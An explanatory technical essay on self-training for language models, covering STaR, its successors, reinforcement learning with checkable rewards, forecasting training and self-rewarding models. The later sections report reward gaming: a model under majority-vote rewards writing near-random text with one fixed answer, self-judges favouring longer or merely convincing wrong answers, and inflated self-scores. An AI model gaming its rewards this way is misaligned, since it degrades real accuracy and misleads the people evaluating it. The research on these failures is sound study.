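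The hint made little difference on GSM8K because it produced few new rationales. Hinted rationales covered 8.5 per cent of the training questions on CommonsenseQA (about 830), but only 0.5 per cent on GSM8K (about 40). This is probably because some answers are easier to work back from than others. The model needs only one plausible sentence to justify "grocery cart", and in column addition the known sum contains every digit that the working should produce. But knowing that the answer to a word problem is 42 gives little idea of which quantities to multiply.

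The gain from the hint on CommonsenseQA also depended on whether the fine-tuning texts included the example rationales. Without them, the hint added nine points, from 60.9 to 69.9 per cent. The hint may partly have made up for the missing examples.

Accuracy doesn't show whether the reasoning improved, especially on CommonsenseQA, where a random guess is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues warn that the filter lets through many poor rationales when guessing often succeeds, as with yes-or-no questions. They had 20 people rank rationales for questions the model answered correctly both before and after training. The raters were 30 per cent more likely to rank the trained model's rationale above the untrained model's than the reverse. This suggests some improvement, though the test used only 50 questions.

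### The rationale as a hidden variable

STaR may look like an improvised recipe, but much of it follows from probability theory. The answer key gives a question x and its right answer y, while the rationale r that connects them is hidden. The model's probability of answering correctly is therefore a sum over every rationale it could write:

p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, use this sum to work out which rationales a model should train on. To make right answers more likely, training should follow the gradient of log p(y | x). They assume that the rationale settles the answer, for example by ending with "The answer is (a)", so that training only needs to change p(r | x). Two facts from calculus then give the result. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, and so the gradient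 of p(r | x) is p(r | x) · ∇ log p(r | x). Together they give

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_r [ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / p(y | x) ] · ∇ log p(r | x)

By Bayes' rule, the expression in square brackets is p(r | x, y), the probability that the model wrote r given that it reached the right answer. The ideal training set is therefore a sample of rationales from this distribution, called the posterior. The filter produces such a sample, because if the model samples freely and a script discards every attempt with a wrong answer, the remaining rationales follow the posterior.

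This makes the loop a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for data with missing parts. The expectation step estimates the missing parts with the current model, and the maximisation step refits the model as if those estimates were data. In STaR, writing and filtering rationales is the expectation step, and fine-tuning is the maximisation step.

Suppose that a model approaches a question with one of three kinds of rationale:

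| Rationale | Chance that the model writes it | Chance that it leads to the right answer | Product | Share of the kept data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Fair | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Strong | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

The products add up to 0.30, the model's success rate, and dividing each product by 0.30 gives that kind of rationale's share of the kept data. Suppose that fine-tuning makes the model reproduce these shares exactly, while each kind of rationale succeeds as often as before. The success rate then rises to 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.54. But the weakest reasoning still makes up a fifth of the kept data, because the model writes it so often that it produces many correct answers despite its low success rate. A second round under the same assumptions would reduce that share to about 4 per cent and raise the success rate to 0.69.

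The original STaR departs from this ideal in two ways. First, the model picks the most likely token at every step instead of sampling, so it writes only one rationale per question, which in this example would probably be the weak one. Zelikman and colleagues had tried sampling at higher temperatures, but it produced more right answers from bad reasoning, and the trained models were worse. Second, their alternative was to give the model the answer as a hint. The model then writes a rationale given both x and y, as the posterior requires, but it does not sample from the posterior. It may write explanations that it would never have found alone, or even reason as usual and paste the right answer at the end, as Phan and colleagues saw in one variant that they abandoned.

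The second departure affects hard questions. Zelikman and colleagues derive STaR as a way to maximise the expected number of right answers, which means maximising p(y | x) instead of its logarithm. Since the gradient of p(y | x) is p(y | x) times the gradient of its logarithm, a question the model solves 1 per cent of the time gets a fiftieth of the weight of one it solves half the time. Phan and colleagues' method, TRICE, stores one rationale for each question and replaces it whenever a new attempt succeeds. If the new attempt fails, the model trains on the stored rationale, provided it is correct, so hard questions keep their weight. TRICE uses the hint only to write the first rationale it stores for each question.

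They compared the methods on Google's PaLM 2 by tuning a learned prompt instead of the model's parameters. On 27 reasoning tasks, most with 150 training questions, TRICE scored 72.8 per cent and STaR 62.0. Rejection sampling, which draws several rationales per question and trains on the successful ones, scored 64.6. On GSM8K, which has far more questions, TRICE's best run scored 77.7 and STaR 53.5, but rejection sampling reached 77.9. STaR probably did worse there mainly because it made a single attempt at each question and then trained repeatedly on the same rationales. On the small tasks, STaR learned to reproduce its rationales almost word for word.

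### More attempts and no hint

Most successors kept the filter and replaced the hint with more attempts. *AdaSTaR* (2025) lists five such methods. In the largest early test, *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied a method called ReST-EM to PaLM 2. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems, or 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process.

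ReST-EM leaves out rationalisation because, in early experiments, it produced many more solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues had found the same fault with high-temperature sampling, which ReST-EM uses successfully. The difference may be due to the models. Phan and colleagues, who also sampled freely, suggest that a stronger model than GPT-J is more likely to write good rationales from the start.

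ReST-EM raised accuracy on new mathematics problems by 5.94 points for a small version of PaLM 2 and by 6.34 for the largest. In programming, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. The largest version gained more in both areas, whereas an earlier study of a similar method had found that the benefit shrank as models grew.

Repeating the loop helped slightly in mathematics. Three rounds brought the largest model to 41.9 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent for a single round with three times as many solutions. In programming, the second round made the model worse on new problems even as it kept improving on the training problems, probably because it was overfitting to a small training set.

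The model also improved more when fine-tuned on its own solutions than on human ones. Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 problems and fine-tuned one copy of the model on a human solution to each, and another copy on one of the model's own correct solutions. They suggest the second copy did better because the model's own solutions are closer to what it would naturally write, which is also the usual argument for on-policy training.

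### A use for the failures

ReST-EM, like STaR, throws away every wrong solution. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses the wrong solutions to train a second model, a verifier, which ranks the solutions written by the first model, the generator. The generator still trains only on correct solutions. When the system is in use, the generator writes many candidate solutions and the verifier picks one.

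The verifier learns by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a way of training on pairs of texts in which one is better. For a problem x with a right solution y⁺ and a wrong one y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ( s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) ), where s(y) = β log [ V(y | x) / G(y | x) ]

Here V is the verifier, G is a fixed reference model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly V must stay close to G. At the start V equals G, both scores are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and, after training, V gives the right solution twice the probability that G does, and the wrong solution half the probability that G does. The difference between the scores is then log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22.

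A verifier can detect weak reasoning that gets past the filter. In the example with three kinds of rationale, the weak kind would appear in 60 of 100 attempts and succeed in 6. Of those 60, the generator trains only on the 6 successes, while the verifier also trains on the 54 failures and so can learn that such reasoning usually goes wrong.

Hosseini and colleagues tested V-STaR on Llama 2 and Code Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. With 64 candidates per problem, it beat earlier self-improvement and verification methods by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. Some of this gain came from extra computation, because the STaR-style models gave only one answer. But V-STaR also beat a majority vote over the same number of answers on GSM8K, so the verifier was adding information. The verifier's benefit levelled off after about 16 candidates. They also tried using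 the verifier during training to choose which correct solutions the generator should learn from, but found no substantial gain.

### The following words as the answer

These methods all need questions with checkable answers. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, removed this requirement by using ordinary text. As the model reads a web page, it writes short hidden thoughts, and the words that come next on the page take the place of the answer key. Those words are in the training data from the start, but they count as later information because the model writes each thought before it sees them. The method has three steps:

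1. After every token on the page, the model writes several alternative thoughts, each between two special markers.
2. The model predicts the next words with and without each thought. A small extra network, the mixing head, decides how far to rely on the prediction made with the thought, so that useless early thoughts do little damage.
3. Each thought earns a reward, and training makes the better thoughts more likely.

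The reward compares a thought with the alternatives at the same place:

reward = log p(next words | this thought) − log p̄(next words)

where p̄ is the average probability across the alternatives. If one thought gives the actual next words a probability of 0.02 and the other gives them 0.01, the average is 0.015 and the rewards are 0.29 and −0.41. The researchers dropped the negative rewards because training was more stable without them. This makes the rule a graded version of STaR's filter, since the model learns only from thoughts that did better than average.

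Quiet-STaR trained Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to generate thoughts that help it predict the text of technical web pages. The model's accuracy rose from 36.3 to 47.2 per cent on CommonsenseQA and from 5.9 to 10.9 per cent on GSM8K, without training on either set of questions. Training on general web text produced smaller gains, to 42.6 and 8.1 per cent. The thoughts hardly improved the prediction of an average word, but they helped with difficult ones. For example, on a page about magnesium nitride, a thought about the reaction that forms it helped the model predict that the next step was heating the magnesium.

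The method takes a lot of computation because the model has to write many tokens of thought for each token of text. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) tries to keep the benefit without this extra computation. It moves the model from easy to hard forms of reasoning in stages, and the last stage uses reinforcement learning to return it to ordinary prediction without written thoughts.

### From filtering to reinforcement learning

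STaR's main heir is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each attempt against an exact answer or a set of tests. Developers use it widely to train models for mathematics and programming. The two methods have closely related update rules. In the derivation by Zelikman and colleagues, STaR's gradient is the average over attempts of

1[the answer is right] · ∇ log p(rationale, answer | question)

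where the first factor is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This has the same form as the basic rule of reinforcement learning, with the 1 or 0 in place of the advantage. The difference is that STaR ignores failed attempts, whereas GRPO also makes them less likely.

The methods also differ in how often they collect new attempts. STaR and ReST-EM gather a large batch and then fine-tune on it for many steps. Singh and colleagues recommend this for very large models because it takes less compute. Standard reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the latest version of the model, so its data stays closer to on-policy, but it normally gives the model no hint on questions it never solves.

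*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes the core of STaR as sampling and verification, and proposes using it to teach strategies for reasoning as well as individual steps. In principle, this approach applies wherever someone can check an answer, even long after the model has given it.

### Learning from events that had not happened yet

Nobody can check a model's answer to a forecasting question when the model gives it. Since 2025, several groups have trained models on such questions after the outcomes were known. In most of these experiments, the events were already over when training began. To recreate the earlier uncertainty, the researchers chose events that happened after the model's training data ended and showed the model only news from before the forecast date.

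Rationalisation would be a poor fit here because outcomes depend partly on luck. If an event had a 10 per cent chance and happened, a model that saw the outcome would write a rationale explaining why it was likely. A simple filter that kept every forecast on the right side of 50 per cent would have a similar flaw, because it would treat a lucky forecast of 99 per cent the same as a careful forecast of 60 per cent. The reward therefore has to depend on the probability the model states. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25.

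Suppose an event has a 90 per cent chance, and one attempt forecasts 90 per cent while another forecasts 100. If the event happens, their scores are 0.01 and 0, where lower is better. If it does not, they are 0.81 and 1. The 90 per cent forecast has a slightly better average score, 0.09 against 0.10, because it does only 0.01 worse when the event happens and 0.19 better when it does not.

The original version of GRPO reverses this result. With two attempts, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference in reward, however small, into advantages of 1 and −1. The overconfident forecast then scores higher nine times out of ten and lower once, by the same margin each time. In the experiments, a model trained this way put 39.3 per cent of its forecasts below 10 per cent or above 90, compared with 7.9 per cent without the division.

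Training on ranked pairs carries the same risk. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) used DPO on pairs of rationales, ranked by how close their forecasts came to the outcome. For an event that did not happen, a forecast of 5 per cent ranked above one of 10 per cent, and the ranking ignored the size of the difference. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts close to 0 or 100 per cent probably mean the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

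Turtel and colleagues' best system combined seven forecasts for each question from a 14-billion-parameter model. The model trained on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones. It saw each question only once, because repeating settled questions led to severe overfitting. On 1,265 later questions, the system scored 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 for the model before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, which was probably far larger. The market's own prices were still clearly better, at 0.151.

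*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to make predictions and another, called the resolver, to determine what happened. The resolver reads later news and reports the outcome, but it is not shown the forecasts and does not grade the reasoning. After training on 5,120 questions, a model with 32 billion parameters improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A related model with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. Before training, the smaller model had done barely better than a constant forecast of 50 per cent, and training halved the average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. Much of the gain may therefore have come from more realistic confidence rather than better foresight.

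Bad reasoning can also easily reach the right answer to a yes-or-no question, a weakness that Zelikman and colleagues pointed out. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead used news articles to generate about 52,000 questions with many possible answers, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model gives an answer and its confidence q. A right answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q², so at a confidence of 0.6 the model gains 0.84 or loses 0.36.

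This reward alone discouraged exploration on hard questions. A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right earns an average of 0.0025, even if the model states its confidence accurately, so the model gains little by looking for such guesses. The researchers therefore added a reward for accuracy, which averages 0.05 for the same guess. Rewarding accuracy alone made the model's confidence less reliable. With both rewards, their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models of the time on questions from May to August 2025.

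More recent systems also train the model to gather its own evidence. *AlphaBet* (2026) has an agent forecast the same event on several dates as new information appears, then uses the final outcome to train the agent on all of those decisions. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let an agent search the web and read pages from before each question's cutoff. After training on more than 2,100 settled questions, the agent scored 0.254 on 265 test questions, against 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 per cent of the cost. A difference of 0.002 on so few questions is effectively a tie. If the score works as it does in the 2025 experiments, forecasting 50 per cent every time would have done about as well as either system, so the questions were evidently very hard.

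*FutureWorld* (2026) applies the method to events that have not happened yet. The system stores each prediction and the steps that led to it, fills in the reward when the outcome is known, and then updates the model. This avoids the risk of later news leaking into the prompt, but training has to wait for the outcomes. If the model changes during the wait, learning from distant events becomes less on-policy, because the stored predictions came from an older version of the model.

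## The case for letting a model grade itself: self-rewarding language models

Learning from known answers requires something to check the model's answer against, such as an answer key, a set of tests or a later event. Many requests, such as those for a letter of complaint or a training plan for a first marathon, have nothing like this. For these, developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its scores to train the language model.

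Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that training a language model with a separate reward model limits what it can learn in two ways. First, the reward model learns only from human preferences, so it is limited by the amount and quality of that data. Second, developers freeze the reward model before they train the language model, so the reward model cannot improve as the language model does. They reason that to surpass people, a model would need better feedback than people can give.

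"Self-Rewarding Language Models" proposes teaching the language model to judge answers itself. Grading an answer by written criteria is a case of following instructions, so a model that gets better at following instructions should also get better at grading. It can then produce better training data for its next round.

### One model in two roles

The researchers started from the pretrained version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. To begin the loop, they took human data from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked answers. They used 3,200 examples to teach the model to answer and 1,630 to teach it to judge. Open Assistant contained rankings but no written evaluations, so the researchers had a model trained on the answering examples write evaluations and kept those whose scores agreed with the human rankings, much as STaR keeps only the reasoning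 that leads to a correct answer.

Each round of self-training then has five steps:

1. A model writes new requests in the style of the human examples. In the main experiments this was a separate, fixed model.
2. The current model writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model grades each answer out of five, with a short justification. It does this three times, and the software averages the scores.
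4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair. If all the scores are equal, the software discards the request.
5. Training on these pairs produces the next model.

The model follows a grading prompt that has it add up points. An answer earns one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. It earns a fourth for being clear, well organised and written as an AI assistant would write it, and a fifth for showing expert knowledge with nothing superfluous.

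This wording greatly affects how well the model judges. Before the model had any training in judging, its scores agreed with people's rankings of pairs of answers 65.1 per cent of the time. With an older prompt, which described the five grades as alternatives to choose from, they agreed only 26.6 per cent of the time, and the model's rankings ran slightly counter to the human ones.

The model also benefits from training on the losing answers. When the researchers left them out and fine-tuned the model on 11,254 answers that had earned full marks, it did no better than the baseline, winning 29 per cent of comparisons and losing 30 per cent.

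### How a pair of answers changes the model

Step 5 uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that trained V-STaR's verifier. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, explain where its loss comes from. The aim is to earn a high reward without moving far from the starting model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here r is the reward for answer y to request x, π is the policy in training, and π_ref is a fixed copy of the policy from the start of the round. The number β is the price of moving away from that copy. For any given reward, the best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives

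r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

A trained policy therefore contains an implicit reward, which is high for the answers that training has made more likely. DPO also assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer y_w to answer y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with the same σ as in V-STaR's loss. The term that depends only on x cancels in the subtraction, which leaves a loss with no separate reward model in it:

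L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

The first logarithm measures how much more likely training has made the winner, and the second does the same for the loser. The loss falls as the first increases relative to the second.

Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.1. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the difference inside σ is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and the loss falls only from 0.69 to 0.63. To reduce the loss to 0.22, training would have to multiply the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's by about a million. If each answer is 300 tokens long, this takes an average change of only about 2 per cent in each token's probability.

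As with the ranked forecasts, the loss ignores how far apart the two scores were.

### Two rounds on Llama 2

The researchers describe three iterations, but the first is fine-tuning on human examples, so the model trained on its own grades only twice. The main test, AlpacaEval, has 805 requests, and GPT-4 compares the model's answer to each with one from GPT-4 Turbo.

| Measure | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
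|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo (per cent) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Agreement with human rankings (per cent) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Average length of answers (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (per cent) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |

GPT-4 judged that the answers had improved, and the researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 requests gave similar results. The model also became a better judge without any new examples of judging, as the argument predicts. However, most of its skill at judging came from people. The human rankings had already raised agreement from 65.1 to 78.7 per cent, and self-training added only three points. The argument ultimately depends on the judge becoming better than people, and agreement with human rankings cannot show that.

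The answers more than doubled in length. Language models used as judges tend to favour long answers, so part of the rise in the win rate may reflect length rather than quality. Yuan and colleagues raise this problem, call their results preliminary, and expect the improvement to level off.

### A later verdict without later facts

When a model grades its own answer, the grade arrives after the answer but adds no outside information, because the model computes it with the same parameters and from only the request and the answer. Training on these grades can therefore improve the model only if judging an answer is easier than writing one.

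Judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A writer has to choose each word before the rest of the answer exists, whereas a judge can read the whole answer. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, for example, but multiplying them to check the result is easy. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap, and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) builds on it.

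Suppose a model answers 40 per cent of questions correctly. As a judge, it accepts 90 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it then accepts 36 right and 18 wrong, so two thirds of the accepted answers are right. If it accepted 90 per cent of both kinds, the accepted answers would be no better than the rest. The model improves by sharpening an ability it already has, and the gain depends on the difference between the two acceptance rates.

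In the numbers example, the model might write four functions for "all numbers from 1 to n" and grade them as follows:

| Code | What it returns for n = 5 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| `list(range(1, n + 1))` | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| the same, with a needless loop | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| `list(range(1, n))` | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| `list(range(n + 1))` | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 |

The first function becomes the winner and the last one the loser. This is useful because the stray zero is a real mistake, and the model caught it when reading the code. But the version this user wanted gets only three points because it leaves out n. If no other function in the group had a worse mistake, it would be the loser, and training would make it less likely.

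A more careful judge could not fix this, because the request does not show which version this user wanted. At best, a judge that noticed the ambiguity could reward an answer that mentions how to leave n out.

### Training the judge, and judging single steps

In the original method, the model improves as a judge only as a side effect of learning to answer. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds direct training in judging. The model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, writes seven answers to each request and judges each one 11 times. The method then picks the answer whose scores varied most, because the judge was least certain about it. In a third role, as meta-judge, the model compares the written judgements of that answer two at a time and decides which follows the grading criteria better. The best and worst judgements form a DPO pair, just as the best and worst answers do.

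The researchers also changed how the software picks answers, to stop them from growing longer. If the scores for a request run from 2 to 5, the setting used in the last round treats all answers above 3.8 as equally good and picks the shortest as the winner. It treats all answers below 3.2 as equally bad and picks the longest as the loser.

After four rounds, the model won 39.4 per cent of comparisons on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, up from 22.9 per cent. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same length control reached 35.5 per cent, so training the judge accounts for about four points of the gain. The average answer stayed at roughly 2,000 characters.

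But the meta-judge, which has the same parameters as the judge, developed its own bias towards higher scores. It preferred the judgement with the higher score in 63 per cent of comparisons in the first round and 98 per cent in the second. Training on these preferences raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. Its agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement did not last.

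Mathematics needed a different fix, because a single score for a long solution gives little idea of where it went wrong, and models are poor at assigning one. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's scores for whole solutions agreed with human evaluations only 32 per cent of the time. When it chose the better of two next steps, agreement was 88 per cent. Part of this difference may arise because a choice between two options is easier to match by chance than a score.

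In their method, the model therefore judges each step as it writes the solution. At each point, it proposes six possible next steps and compares them in pairs, and each step earns a point for every comparison it wins. The model adds the highest-scoring step to the solution. That step and the lowest-scoring one also form a DPO pair, so the training signal applies to one step instead of the whole solution.

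The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests before and after three rounds of self-training on models from the Qwen2.5-Math series.

| Model and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, whole solutions | 51.9 | 53.1 |
| 7 billion parameters, single steps | 51.3 | 55.7 |
| 72 billion parameters, whole solutions | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| 72 billion parameters, single steps | 55.9 | 60.6 |

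Judging single steps clearly did better, but the averages give a lot of weight to two small tests, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems). Most of the larger model's gain came from solving eight more of these 70 problems. On the other four tests, the larger model gained about 1.3 points on average and the smaller model about 2.5.

The method also relied on considerable outside help at the start. A process reward model, trained on a public dataset of labelled reasoning steps, selected the first pairs, and OpenAI's o1 wrote the explanations from which the models learned to judge. After this preparation, the smaller model judged 92.8 per cent of test pairs correctly and the larger one 95.6 per cent. Three rounds later, the models were better at mathematics but no better at judging, with scores of 92.2 and 95.6 per cent.

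### Gains that reverse

Chen and colleagues tested how long self-judged training keeps working. Their baseline was a version of Llama 3 that graded its own answers with the five-point prompt but didn't have the special training in judging. Its win rate on the length-corrected AlpacaEval started at 18.2 per cent, rose to 20.3 and then 21.8 in the first two rounds, and fell to 16.9 in the third, below where it started.

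Their own method, DICE, starts from a model that has already had one round of DPO on human preferences. It scores new answers by the implicit reward in the formula above instead of written grades, so an answer scores highly if training on those preferences made it more likely. With Llama 3, this worked better than written grades but followed the same pattern, with results of 25.1, 27.6 and then 20.6 per cent. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same requests in every round contributed to the decline, and note that other self-training methods have also stopped improving after about three rounds.

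Without a correction for length bias, the winning answers in DICE's first training set were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. The researchers applied a small penalty per character, chosen so that the average difference nearly disappeared. In one test on another model, Zephyr, this raised the length-corrected win rate from 13.3 to 18.9 per cent.

Length bias is easy to measure and correct, but a judge can also favour answers that merely sound right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on GSM8K, whose right answers are known. A 4-billion-parameter model judged its own answers and trained on the results, while Zhou separately counted its correct answers using an answer key the model never saw. The prompt left no room for reasoning before the answer, which kept accuracy low.

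After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94 per cent of answers, up from 72 per cent, while the share that were correct went from 21 to 20 per cent.

Before training, 21 per cent of the model's answers were right. The judge accepted 96 per cent of those and 65 per cent of the wrong ones, so its overall acceptance rate was 0.21 × 0.96 + 0.79 × 0.65, or about 0.72. Training could raise this rate by making more answers right or by making the wrong ones more convincing. It did the second, and afterwards the judge accepted 91 per cent of wrong answers. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward and changed nothing else, the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about three points.

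Two models that had taken no part in the training also accepted more of the same wrong answers after it: a Llama model went from 48 to 57 per cent, and a Gemma model from 76 to 92 per cent. The problem was therefore broader than a judge preferring its own writing. Even a panel that required all three judges to agree accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers. Adding judges from other companies helps little if they all respond to how plausible an answer sounds.

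The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it can be largest when a model is weak. When the model could reason before answering, it started at 84 per cent accuracy, and the gap after training was only 9 percentage points.

Zhou's remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer first. The judge then accepted only 1.2 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 72 per cent when it was asked to recompute the solution with the answer in view. This worked well partly because the judge could reason, and solved about 93 per cent of these problems, whereas the model had written its answers without reasoning. The judge's advantage over the writer was therefore unusually large. The remedy also requires a final answer that software can compare, so it would not work for a letter or a marathon plan.

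### A majority vote as the judge

For questions with short final answers, a model can also grade itself by voting. Shafayat and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each mathematics problem 32 times. Attempts that ended in the most common answer got a reward of 1, and the others got 0. The model's most common answer replaces the answer key used in ordinary reinforcement learning.

With self-grading, the model's accuracy on three tests it had not trained on roughly doubled at its peak, whichever of three training sets the researchers used. On two of the sets, peak accuracy matched that of training with the right answers. On the third and hardest, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem.

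This behaviour earns the highest possible reward, because attempts that all give the same answer always agree with the majority. It is also hard to escape, because when every attempt gets a reward of 1, every advantage is zero and nothing pushes the model back toward solving the problem.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that correctly calculated in its reasoning that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, but then gave 0 as its final answer. The model also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the correct formula.

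Even without a total collapse, voting strengthens whichever answer is already most common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, rewarding agreement with the majority drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. By this logic, a model that gives the same wrong answer to a question 45 per cent of the time and the right one 40 per cent of the time should end up always getting that question wrong.

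That makes the early success puzzling. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain it by looking at a whole batch of questions instead of one. Training adds up the changes from hundreds of questions and applies them to the same parameters, so a question's own label accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answer to it. The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on whether their errors point in the same direction. A hundred errors of equal size add up to 100 times one error if they all point the same way, but only about 10 times if their directions are unrelated.

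In tests on five models, the errors from majority voting were about as unrelated to each other as random noise. Allowing for noise from the choice of questions, the average update pointed in the same direction as one based on the right answers. In one model's first batch, the update made the right answer more likely on 82 per cent of the 76 questions where the majority answer was wrong.

When the researchers then flipped up to 30 per cent of the correct labels at random, the direction of the update did not change, but flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length ruined it. Judges that consistently prefer long or confident answers make this second kind of error, because the preference affects every question. The explanation is therefore a stronger argument for majority voting than for written grades.

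The result for voting covers only single updates, and a full training run with the right answers still did better than one with voting. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where a model has the same misconception about many questions, or where it sees the same questions so often that errors on them accumulate.

### What the 2026 guarantees cover

The first mathematical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding came in early 2026, from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. Their model does not write a grade. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model πₜ gives it:

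rₜ(x, y) = log πₜ(y | x)

Each round seeks a new policy with a high average reward that stays close to the old one. If k is the weight on the reward relative to the KL divergence, the exact solution is

πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x)^(1+k)

The formula raises every probability to a power and then rescales the results. Suppose k is 1, so each probability is squared, and the model writes the inclusive version of the numbers function 90 per cent of the time and the exclusive version 10 per cent of the time. The squares are 0.81 and 0.01, so after one round the shares are about 98.8 and 1.2 per cent. The likelier answer always becomes more likely, because the formula doesn't take into account whether it is right or what the user wanted.

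The theorems describe how well real training can approximate this solution from a limited number of samples. This depends mainly on the average, over all requests, of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. If that probability is always 1 per cent, for example, the average is 100. When the average is large compared with the number of samples, a single round can fail, meaning that the new model gives its own most likely answer a probability of one half or less. Over repeated rounds, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, and the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds.

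The proof makes three main assumptions:

- The family of models under consideration contains the ideal solution.
- The probability of the most likely answer never falls below some fixed level, for any request in any round.
- The most likely answer always leads the runner-up by some fixed margin.

The second assumption is hard to satisfy for long answers. If each token of a 300-token answer has a 95 per cent probability, the whole answer has a probability of about one in five million. The guarantee still holds in principle, but it may require an enormous number of samples.

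The larger difficulty is that a reward based on log-probability cannot disagree with the model's probabilities, because the model's most likely answer always gets the highest reward. Self-grading is useful because a written verdict can differ from those probabilities. In the numbers example, a model might often write `range(n + 1)` and then mark it down for the stray zero. Fu and colleagues defend their choice by citing experiments in which rewards based on log-probability beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. However, their theorems explain how a model becomes confident and consistent, and a model can be both while giving wrong answers, for example by answering 0 to everything.

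### Adding a check from outside

Some of the failures above can be remedied with a little outside information. Shafayat and colleagues found that they needed correct answers for only 1 per cent of their hardest training set to tell when to stop training, before accuracy collapsed. Chen and colleagues mixed some of the original human preferences back into each round. The best share of original preferences was half for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama 3, whose own answers were better to begin with.

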